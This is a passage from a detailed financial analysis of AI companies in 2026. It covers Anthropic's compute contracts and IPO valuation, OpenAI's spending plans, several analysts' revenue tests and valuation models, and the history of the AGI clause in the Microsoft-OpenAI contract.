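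| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same total, updated | Observer |

The part that Anthropic can't cancel is smaller. Reuters put it at about 80 per cent of the September total, or $414 billion, and AIStockWire counted $441.7 billion in November. In Tom's Hardware's list, the contracts that Anthropic can leave only after a default or a supplier's failure add up to about $495 billion.

The payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from the end of the first year through 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that until 2045. Amodei's example of a fatal order was much larger, at $1 trillion a year.

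Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level and costs other than computing still took 45 per cent of it, Anthropic would lose about $33 billion in the year to September 2027. It could cover that loss from its reserves, which were about $131.8 billion before its stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*. To keep computing costs at 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of $122 billion over that year, which requires growth of about 25 per cent a quarter. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter.

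The investor Michael Burry, who is sceptical of AI companies, made a more pessimistic estimate. According to Asianet Newsable, he thinks Anthropic's revenue has to grow by at least 11.6 per cent a month through 2027 for the company to meet its commitments. From October's run rate, that growth would bring revenue to about $380 billion a year by the end of 2027, roughly three times the average annual payment due after that. Burry's figure looks too high unless Anthropic signs many more contracts or its other costs grow almost as fast as its revenue.

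Kahn pointed to a more serious weakness: Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Usage fees made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. In September, Anthropic's backlog of contracted business was only $13.8 billion. The company now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending for several years.

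### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

The table gives the main terms reported by Tom's Hardware. A serious breach here means one that the supplier fails to fix.

| Supplier | Amount | End date | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn | Five years from the start of each lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
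| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | After a serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | After a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | After a serious breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | For $34.9bn of it, if Lambda doesn't lease the site in time; otherwise after a serious breach or missed delivery |
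| AMD | More than $20bn | – | After a serious breach |

According to Mint's *Explained*, the Amazon contract commits Anthropic to buying at least $110 billion of services by April 2036. If Anthropic buys only $80 billion by then, it must still pay Amazon the other $30 billion.

The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest to leave. In May, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The price has since risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so leaving with 90 days' notice would cost about $9.3 billion, compared with up to $120.5 billion for the whole contract. But SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, can cancel on the same terms, so it could take the computing power away when Anthropic most needs it.

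If Anthropic stopped paying for equipment it can't return, other companies would share the loss. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance chips for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic defaulted and the equipment sold for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom would pay the difference, up to about $43 billion. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

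Shareholders could lose money long before a default. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares. The notes pay 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom could convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price. Slow revenue growth would therefore leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

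### OpenAI's changing plans

In 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's target was roughly $600 billion through 2030. By July the company had raised the target to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026).

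Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, described a July presentation in which OpenAI planned to spend still more, $856 billion. That figure may not be comparable, because it covers infrastructure as well as computing. OpenAI projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage each year, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the planned spending. Yet OpenAI expected to use up only $278 billion of cash, $27 billion less than it had projected in May. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction.

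OpenAI can revise these plans. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, some of them at their maximum value. Oracle has about $300 billion of the total, Microsoft $250 billion and Amazon $138 billion. The public documents don't say whether OpenAI can cancel its contracts with these three companies, which total $688 billion, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if its revenue fell short.

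According to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for about five years from 2027. That works out at $60 billion a year for this contract alone, more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue of about $50 billion. When investors learned in early December that this revenue had stopped growing, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 per cent in a day and those of Cerebras, a smaller chip supplier, fell 17.7 per cent.

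Two weeks earlier, Oracle had tried to reassure investors. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reported that the company said it had raised all the money it needed for the project. That removes some doubt about whether Oracle can build the data centres, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can pay for them.

### Cahn's test for the whole industry

In two essays, *AI's $200B Question* (2023) and *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of Sequoia Capital asked how much revenue the industry would need. He started with Nvidia's annual rate of chip sales to data centres and doubled it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result to give the companies using the computing a 50 per cent gross margin.

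The method put the required revenue at $200 billion for $50 billion of chip sales, and at $600 billion for $150 billion. After subtracting a generous estimate of actual AI revenue, Cahn found a gap of $125 billion in the first essay and $500 billion in the second. AI companies have since grown, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But every new chip order raises the revenue they need, and chip sales of $400 billion a year would require $1.6 trillion.

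Cahn's totals are easy to misread because chips bought in one year earn money for several. If the chips last five years, each year's bill can be spread over five years. With sales that have tripled every year to reach $150 billion, the industry then needs about $180 billion of revenue this year, not $600 billion. If sales stay at $150 billion for another four years, the revenue needed keeps rising until it reaches the full $600 billion a year.

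Nvidia's sales are also a less complete measure than they used to be, since much of Anthropic's computing will use chips from Google and Amazon. Some computing earns money that nobody reports as AI revenue, for example by helping a social network choose which ads to show.

Amodei's estimates for the industry avoid some of these problems because his cost figure is already annual and doesn't depend on whose chips the companies use. In February he guessed that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and roughly triple that each year. He estimated the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, which the table doubles to allow for Cahn's 50 per cent margin.

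| Year | Capacity | Annual cost | Annual revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 to 15 gigawatts | $100bn to $225bn | $200bn to $450bn |
| 2027 | 30 to 40 gigawatts | $300bn to $600bn | $600bn to $1.2tn |
| 2028 | 100 gigawatts | $1tn to $1.5tn | $2tn to $3tn |
| 2029 | 300 gigawatts | $3tn to $4.5tn | $6tn to $9tn |

Amodei worked out these figures in his head, and construction could easily be slower than he projected. The building in the 2029 row would require more revenue than the $5 trillion to $6 trillion market that Damodaran accepts, so either revenue will have to exceed his estimate or companies will have to slow their building before then.

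Analysts at JPMorgan made a lower estimate in November 2025. They calculated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10 per cent return. That is six times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. If the two companies double their revenue every year, their revenue alone will reach that level in early 2029.

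## What a trillion-dollar valuation assumes

JPMorgan's analysts started from what the AI industry will spend and worked out how much revenue would pay for it. Investors can do something similar with a reverse valuation, which starts from a company's share price and works out what future revenue and profit would justify it. They can then compare that revenue with forecasts, although the method can't show whether the price is right.

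### From a price to a revenue figure

The simplest version needs four assumptions: how many years an investor will hold the shares (T), the yearly return they require, the company's profit margin by then, and its price-earnings ratio (the price of the whole company divided by its yearly profit).

revenue needed in year T = price × (1 + required return)^T / (price-earnings ratio × profit margin)

Suppose an investor buys at a valuation of $2 trillion and wants a return of 10 per cent a year for five years. The company must then be worth $3.22 trillion ($2 trillion × 1.1⁵) at the end. If buyers then pay 25 times yearly profit, that profit must be $129 billion. If the company keeps 25 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, its yearly revenue must be $515 billion. At a starting valuation of $1.5 trillion, the required revenue is $387 billion.

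The ratio and margin here are illustrations, since nobody knows what investors will pay for profits in 2031 or how much competition will reduce margins. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the price held at $2 trillion.

| Assumption | Central value | Lower value | Revenue needed | Higher value | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required return | 10% | 8% | $470bn | 15% | $644bn |
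| Years | 5 | 3 | $426bn | 10 | $830bn |
| Price-earnings ratio | 25 | 15 | $859bn | 35 | $368bn |
| Profit margin | 25% | 10% | $1.29tn | 40% | $322bn |

The longer a company takes to mature, the more revenue it needs to justify today's price, because the return investors require compounds while they wait. Aswath Damodaran calculated that a $2 trillion price for Anthropic could require about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the business takes ten years to mature, and nearly $2 trillion if it takes fifteen, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah’*. He assumed a 30 per cent operating margin and a 10 per cent cost of capital, which is the return that a company's investors and lenders together require. His ten-year figure is higher than the table's $830 billion mainly because he expects a mature company to sell for a lower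 multiple of its profit, about 14 times operating profit before tax.

The formula also assumes the number of shares stays the same. If a company issues 10 per cent more shares over the five years, each existing share represents a smaller part of the business, so the revenue needed rises by 10 per cent.

### Why one offer had two valuations

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November 2026. Some reports valued the company at about $1.0 trillion at the top of that range and others at $1.4 trillion. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, explained that the lower figure counts shares outstanding and the higher one is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares the company may issue later.

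| Shares counted | Number | Value at $78 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offer and private placement | 13.07bn | $1.02tn |
| Employees' options, less the price they pay to use them | 1.77bn | $138bn |
| Restricted shares that employees have not yet earned | 1.07bn | $84bn |
| Shares issued since September | 0.03bn | $2bn |
| Shares set aside for future grants to staff | 2.05bn | $160bn |
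| Total | 17.99bn | $1.40tn |

A buyer should probably use a figure between the two. Employees will almost certainly use their options, because they can buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and most restricted shares will reach their owners too. The shares set aside for future grants will pay for work that nobody has done yet, so they belong with the company's future costs. Leaving out those shares gives a valuation of $1.24 trillion at $78 a share.

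### From $2 trillion to $83 a share and back

The $2 trillion figure came from existing shareholders. Gerut (2026) reported in August that several of them had told the Financial Times they expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion or more. People were still discussing that price in early October, before Anthropic disclosed at an investor event that its growth had slowed in the third quarter. Reuters reported in *Anthropic moves toward historic IPO as revenue reaches $16.3B*, published by the Cyprus Mail, that some current and prospective investors had cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week.

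By the formula above, those investors had cut the revenue they expected in 2031 from $515 billion to $387 billion, or had become less willing to pay for it. One quarter of slower growth could justify the lower forecast if they had been extrapolating from the second quarter. But share prices were falling generally, and investors had other worries. Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View* listed some that The Wall Street Journal had reported, including political opposition to data centres and funds that already owned too many AI shares.

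Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell 980 million shares at $83, above the top of its price range, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The $2 trillion in that headline is based on the opening price of $111.50 and seems to count every possible share, including those set aside for future grants. The shares outstanding were worth $1.28 trillion at the end of the first day, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026).

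Most prices in the next table come from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). The 3 December close comes from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026), and the 4 December prices come from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

| Date | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, highest | $115.10 |
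| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |
| 4 December, highest | $124.17 |
| 4 December, 9.47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 |

The price rose 68 per cent from its low on 25 November to its high on 4 December, which raised the revenue needed in 2031 from about $250 billion to about $430 billion, counting only shares outstanding. Some of the news behind the rise had little to do with Anthropic's sales. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) linked the rally to Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence, during which AI shares fell sharply. Pejic mentioned reports that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards, which is at least evidence about what they can do. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reported that the shares will join the Nasdaq 100 index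 on 21 December, and that JPMorgan expects index funds to buy more than $12 billion of them as a result.

At the close on 3 December, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth $1.62 trillion. Including employees' existing options and restricted shares, the total was about $1.96 trillion, roughly back to the price that investors had rejected in October.

### Bernstein's figure and Goldman's forecast

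Shortly after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated in his newsletter econjared that the company would need $519 billion in yearly revenue by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion price. That is $80 billion more than Google's current yearly revenue, and more than 14 times Google's inflation-adjusted revenue five years after it went public. He estimated that if Anthropic's revenue reached only about half of the $519 billion, the company would lose half its value, or $1 trillion.

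Bernstein assumed a 10 per cent return, a price-earnings ratio of 21.3 (the average for large American technology companies) and an operating margin of 30 per cent (23.7 per cent after tax). With those assumptions, Anthropic would need $638 billion in revenue. His published figure instead fits either a starting price of about $1.6 trillion or a price-earnings ratio of about 26. He called his assumptions conservative, but at the sector's median operating margin of 23.9 per cent, the revenue needed would be about $800 billion. One of his readers added that Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have several businesses to fall back on, while Anthropic has one. That is a reason to expect a lower price-earnings ratio for Anthropic than for its larger rivals.

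Goldman Sachs, the bank that led Anthropic's share sale, expects more revenue than Bernstein's test requires. The Financial Times' *Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic revenue to exceed $600bn by 2030* (2026) reported the forecast nine days before trading began. According to El Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار*, a summary of the Financial Times' report, Goldman described its model orally to a possible investor. Teleborsa's *Anthropic, per Goldman Sachs il fatturato sfiorerà i 700 miliardi di dollari* (2026) put the 2030 revenue forecast at $685 billion. A dash means these reports give no figure.

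| Year | Revenue | Operating profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $52bn | – | –$12.8bn in the fourth quarter |
| 2027 | $136bn | –$40.4bn | –$65.7bn |
| 2028 | – | Loss | Negative |
| 2029 | $442bn | Profit | Negative |
| 2030 | Over $600bn | $65.2bn | $33.6bn |

The near-term revenue figures look reachable. If Anthropic's sales in November and December matched October's, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion. Reaching $136 billion in 2027 would then take growth of about 6 per cent a month. Goldman's forecast is much bolder after that, with revenue more than tripling by 2029. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) noted that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely grow even 100 per cent a year. If growth were steady between 2027 and 2029, Goldman's forecast would imply revenue of about $245 billion in 2028. Anthropic reportedly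 expects $190 billion to $200 billion that year, about a fifth less.

Goldman had a reason to be optimistic, because it earns fees from the share sale, and investors who believe its forecast will pay more. It also led SpaceX's listing in June, and before the listing it predicted that SpaceX's AI revenue would grow a hundredfold, from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $322 billion in 2030. The two forecasts add up to more than $900 billion for two companies. But Goldman also forecast losses and cash outflows, and a bank that only wanted to sell shares could have given investors a more cheerful forecast.

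Those losses matter because Goldman expects an operating margin of about 10 per cent in 2030. After tax at 21 per cent, the profit would be about $52 billion. At 25 times profit, Anthropic would be worth $1.3 trillion at the end of 2030, or about $880 billion today, discounted at 10 per cent a year. To justify $1.5 trillion today, investors in 2030 would have to pay 43 times that year's profit. If the company kept 25 per cent of $600 billion in revenue after tax, it would be worth about $2.6 trillion today at 25 times profit. So an investor who accepts Goldman's revenue forecast still has to decide whether margins will more than double after 2030.

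Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent in the first nine months of 2026, but Goldman forecasts several years of outflows. Hindustan Times attributes this to Anthropic's plan to buy chips and install them in rented data centres instead of relying only on cloud companies. Buying chips costs more at first but saves money later. According to Teleborsa, Goldman expects computing investment to reach nearly $400 billion by the end of the decade.

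### Damodaran's model

Damodaran valued Anthropic using a full discounted cash flow model whose inputs are public. He expects the company's revenue to approach $1 trillion in 2036. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he reasoned that cheap AI for the mass market should earn a margin of about 10 per cent and the best models about 40 per cent, so a company with three-quarters of its revenue from the best models would earn 32.5 per cent. He subtracted five percentage points for the cost of regulation, which left 27.5 per cent. He also assumed that each dollar of new investment would bring in three dollars of revenue, and used an initial cost of capital of 9.74 per cent.

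The model put Anthropic's shares at $1.475 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* also reports his best and worst cases.

| | Worst | Base | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | $200bn | $1tn | $1.5tn |
| Value of the shares | –$373bn | $1.475tn | $4.04tn |

A negative value means the company would not survive. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid, so at worst their shares are worth zero. In the best case, the operating margin is 40 per cent, regulation costs nothing and computing becomes cheaper.

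Damodaran asked readers to submit their own valuations, which together came out closer to $1 trillion, according to NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'*. Many thought his 9.74 per cent cost of capital was too low for such a risky company. He answered that critics should challenge his forecasts of revenue and margins, and that raising the discount rate until the price looks right explains nothing. That is a sensible rule for arguing about companies, but the rate still matters a great deal. Raising it to 12 per cent for the first ten years reduces the value of all later cash flows by 18 per cent. If investors demand 12 per cent permanently and cash grows at 4 per cent a year, that value falls by about 41 per cent.

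Damodaran later raised his estimates of computing and regulatory costs, which lowered his valuation to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. He said that being so close to "a banker's price" terrified him, because he prefers to buy well below his own estimate. The close match doesn't show that $83 was the right price. A buyer at $83 paid about 8 per cent more than Damodaran's estimate, so Anthropic had to do slightly better than his base case to justify the price. At the 3 December close, the shares cost 57 per cent more than his estimate.

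### OpenAI at $1.25 trillion

OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, close to Anthropic's, though it earns less and loses more. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of about $13.6 billion, 24 times Anthropic's, on revenue of $10 billion.

Under the same assumptions as before, OpenAI's price of $1.25 trillion requires revenue of $322 billion in five years. Reaching that from annualised revenue of $50 billion takes growth of about 45 per cent a year. Anthropic needs almost the same growth to justify $2 trillion, starting from its October run rate of $81 billion. Investors who accept OpenAI's price are therefore assuming it can grow as fast as Anthropic, although its revenue was flat in October and November. The plan OpenAI presented in July was more ambitious, with $350 billion of revenue in 2030.

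Pejic calls OpenAI's position a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than in the previous sale, which leaves recent investors with a loss and makes staff options worth less. Public investors can now compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, and Pejic sees no reason for them to choose OpenAI without a large discount. Listing at a discount would raise less money for computing, but if OpenAI waits, it has to keep persuading private investors to pay the higher price.

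OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and can afford to wait for a while. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of the third quarter, enough to cover over two years of operating losses at that quarter's rate. Its advertising business, started in 2026, has reached $3 billion of annualised revenue. A successful model in early 2027 could change its prospects quickly, as GPT-6 did in September.

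### Value beyond the forecast

Goldman's forecast shows almost no cash for shareholders before 2031. The $33.6 billion of free cash flow it expects in 2030 is less than the outflow in 2027. Rolfes had calculated in June that Anthropic would need about four times as much free cash flow in 2030 to justify a price of only $965 billion. Anyone who believes Goldman's figures and pays $1.5 trillion is therefore paying for cash flow after the forecast ends.

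Suppose Anthropic's free cash flow grows 30 per cent a year for seven years after 2030, reaching about $210 billion in 2037, and 3 per cent a year after that. At a 10 per cent required return, those cash flows are worth about $1.4 trillion today. More than three-quarters of that value comes from the years after 2037, so forecasts for 2030 can help an investor judge Anthropic's progress but aren't enough to determine what it is worth.

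The formula at the start of this section puts all those later years into the price-earnings ratio. For a company that pays out all its profit, the usual formula for cash growing at a steady rate g gives

price-earnings ratio = 1 / (required return – g)

At a required return of 10 per cent, a price-to-earnings ratio of 25 implies that profit will grow 6 per cent a year for ever, which would make it 18 times as large after fifty years. An ordinary-looking ratio of 25 for 2031 can therefore be a more optimistic assumption than the revenue forecast.

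### Where AGI appears in the models

None of these models has a separate line for AGI. Bernstein doesn't need one, because he only calculates how much revenue would justify the price. The published parts of Goldman's model divide 2030 revenue into $586 billion from businesses and about $100 billion from everything else. If Goldman assumes AGI will arrive, that assumption is built into the growth rate.

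Damodaran's estimate of the market's size assumes something close to AGI. He expects the most powerful models to displace highly paid office workers and create a market of $5 trillion or more, of which Anthropic would take up to a fifth. He doesn't give a date or a probability for this. The only probability in his model is for Anthropic's failure, which he puts at 10 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Kiszámolta a világ egyik legismertebb vállalatértékelési szakértője, mennyit érhet az Anthropic* (2026). He assumes failure would halve the value of the business, so this risk lowers that value by 5 per cent on average.

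A revenue forecast can implicitly depend on AGI. The earlier calculation, based on the world's $50 trillion wage bill, assumed that AI companies charged a tenth of the wage for the work they took over and that one company had 30 per cent of the market. Under those assumptions, revenue of $515 billion requires AI to do work that now accounts for 34 per cent of all wages. Damodaran's $1 trillion requires 67 per cent, which is hard to imagine without AGI. If AI companies could charge a quarter of the wage, those percentages would fall to 14 and 27. An investor who doesn't expect AGI can still believe the forecasts, but only by assuming high prices, a very large market share or that AI will do a lot of work that nobody pays for today.

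Investors could instead treat AGI as a separate scenario with its own probability. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1 trillion without AGI, roughly what Damodaran's readers thought, and $10 trillion with it. Then

chance of AGI needed = (price – value without AGI) / (value with AGI – value without AGI)

A price of $1.5 trillion requires a 5.6 per cent chance, and $2 trillion requires 11.1 per cent. An investor who writes the scenario down has to defend both the probability and the $10 trillion. But outsiders can't infer what investors believe from the price alone, because someone who thinks Anthropic is worth $1.475 trillion without AGI needs only a 0.3 per cent chance to pay $1.5 trillion.

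Raising the long-term growth rate to allow for AGI is the least reliable method. If investors require a 10 per cent return, growth of 8 per cent for ever gives a price-earnings ratio of 50, and growth of 9 per cent gives 100. With growth of 10 per cent, the formula has no finite answer. An investor with only a vague feeling that AGI will speed up growth can therefore justify almost any price.

### How long the profits last

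Companies don't last forever, although it is convenient to assume that their profits will. In an interview, Ritholtz (2023, *Transcript*) introduced Damodaran as someone who studies why company life cycles have become shorter over the past few decades. AI could shorten them further. If it makes it easy to copy a product or start a competing business, investors can't assume that any company's profits will last as long as they used to.

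The table uses the same 10 per cent return, 6 per cent growth and 25 per cent margin, except that profits end after a given number of years. The ratio is the one buyers would pay in 2031.

| Profits last for | Price-earnings ratio | Revenue needed in 2031 for a $2tn price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.7 | $1.66tn |
| 20 years | 13.1 | $985bn |
| 30 years | 16.8 | $768bn |
| 50 years | 21.1 | $611bn |
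| For ever | 25 | $515bn |

Frontier AI companies face this risk themselves. Patel thought a company that stopped training new models would keep its margin for perhaps two months, so Anthropic's profits depend on retaking the lead with each new generation. Supporters can reply that AGI might make a lead permanent, if the company with the best model uses it to build the next one, but a rival that reached AGI first could just as easily end Anthropic's profits.

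Faster profit growth doesn't always make up for profits that end sooner. Buyers who require a 10 per cent return would pay 25 times the coming year's profit for a company whose profits grew 6 per cent a year forever. If profits instead grew 12 per cent a year but fell to zero after twenty years, those buyers would pay 21.7 times.

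## Contracts that depend on reaching AGI

Investors can value OpenAI or Anthropic without saying what AGI is or when it will arrive, but for almost seven years a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI required somebody to decide. It contained an AGI trigger, a term under which money or rights change hands when a company reaches AGI or a stand-in for it. The companies rewrote the trigger in 2023 and 2025 and dropped it in April 2026.

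### 2019: Microsoft's rights stop at AGI

Microsoft made its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, and received an option to invest a second billion and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. The licence excluded AGI. The contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

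OpenAI's website said that the non-profit's board, which had six members in 2023, would decide when the company had reached AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that this was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He thought it could lead to a "big dispute", however, because Microsoft wanted profits and the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had a different mission.

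Declaring AGI early would have let OpenAI keep its best system from Microsoft and sell it through other companies, while Microsoft benefited from every year of delay. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make money mainly from Azure, its cloud business, rather than from its investment return. But an early declaration would have been risky for OpenAI while it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

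The definition left a lot open to dispute. Suppose office work earns 45 per cent of the world's wages and an AI does all of it better than people. The AI meets the definition if "most economically valuable work" means only work done on a computer, but not if it includes building, nursing and driving. The published definition also leaves unclear whether an AI outperforms a person if it does better work at ten times the cost.

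Some Microsoft executives considered the AGI term "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, but Microsoft agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI. Microsoft may also have expected the term never to matter. If it stood to lose rights worth $10 billion and saw a 1 per cent chance of AGI during the contract, the term's expected cost was $100 million. If OpenAI put the chance at 50 per cent, the same term was worth $5 billion to OpenAI. Companies that disagree this much about AGI can therefore both be pleased with the deal when they sign it.

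### 2023: AGI as $100 billion of profit

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, the companies added a definition of "sufficient AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's account of documents OpenAI gave investors. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive under the cap on their returns. That maximum was about $100 billion.

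Reports disagree about how the profit test fitted with the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra requirement, which would have protected Microsoft because a system had to both outperform people and make the money. A later article in The Decoder describes sufficient AGI as something OpenAI's board could declare to end Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Futurism presents it as a further option for OpenAI. On that reading, the test would have given OpenAI a second way to end those rights.

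The profit test makes most sense as a repayment condition. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI could pay the early investors everything it owed them. This protected Microsoft better than a judgement about intelligence would have, but it meant that reaching AGI under the contract depended on prices, costs and competition as well as on what the technology could do.

The table uses invented figures to show how poorly profit can indicate capability. Profits are added up over the years, so a business with modest annual profits can reach $100 billion if it lasts long enough.

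| Product | Yearly revenue | Yearly costs | Yearly profit | Time to $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programming tool that can do nothing else | $25bn | $10bn | $15bn | Under 7 years |
| A system that can do most work, with no rival | $500bn | $250bn | $250bn | 5 months |
| The same system after rivals force its price down | $255bn | $250bn | $5bn | 20 years |

The programming tool passes the test well before the general system that has to compete on price. The general system would never pass if OpenAI gave it away. Goldman Sachs' forecast for Anthropic is a less extreme example. Goldman expects Anthropic to earn $65.2 billion of operating profit in 2030. At that rate, a company would make $100 billion in about a year and a half, regardless of what its models could do.

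Under the reported wording, OpenAI's systems also needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, so the board didn't have to wait for the money. At the end of 2024, OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, but it could still have argued that its current model would earn $100 billion if the company stopped spending on the next one. As in Dario Amodei's example, a model can be profitable while its developer loses billions of dollars training the next one. Microsoft could have answered that customers would soon leave if there were no next model.

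### The trigger as a bargaining tool

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were taking the AGI trigger in their contract seriously. Futurism reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, and Microsoft could have sued if they had done so. Sam Altman suggested that AGI was close. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 per cent a year.

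Nadella's scepticism didn't protect Microsoft, because a company that thinks AGI is decades away can still lose its contractual rights next year if the other party declares AGI and a court accepts the declaration.

Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the AGI clause and OpenAI refused, according to The Information's reporting in The Sun Malaysia. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company, which weakened its bargaining position. Tom's Hardware reported that $10 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the two companies reaching an agreement by the end of 2025. It also quoted a Financial Times source who called the clause "a negotiating chit". The clause was therefore useful to OpenAI in negotiations even if OpenAI never invoked it.

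### October 2025: an expert panel

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI's board no longer had the final decision. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify this. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

The companies also limited the effects of declaring AGI. Microsoft's licence would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier contract had reportedly barred until 2030. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

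The next table compares these terms with those that replaced them six months later. An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. The 20 per cent figures come from press reports.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
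| Where OpenAI can sell its models | API only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20% of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of what it earns selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |

OpenAI still had a strong reason to want the panel to verify AGI early, since that would end both Microsoft's exclusive rights and the payments. If OpenAI's revenue grows at a steady rate from about $36 billion in 2026 to the $350 billion it has projected for 2030, and the 20 per cent applies to all of it, the payments for 2028 to 2030 come to about $132 billion. On the October terms, OpenAI would have saved that much if the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027 instead of 2030.

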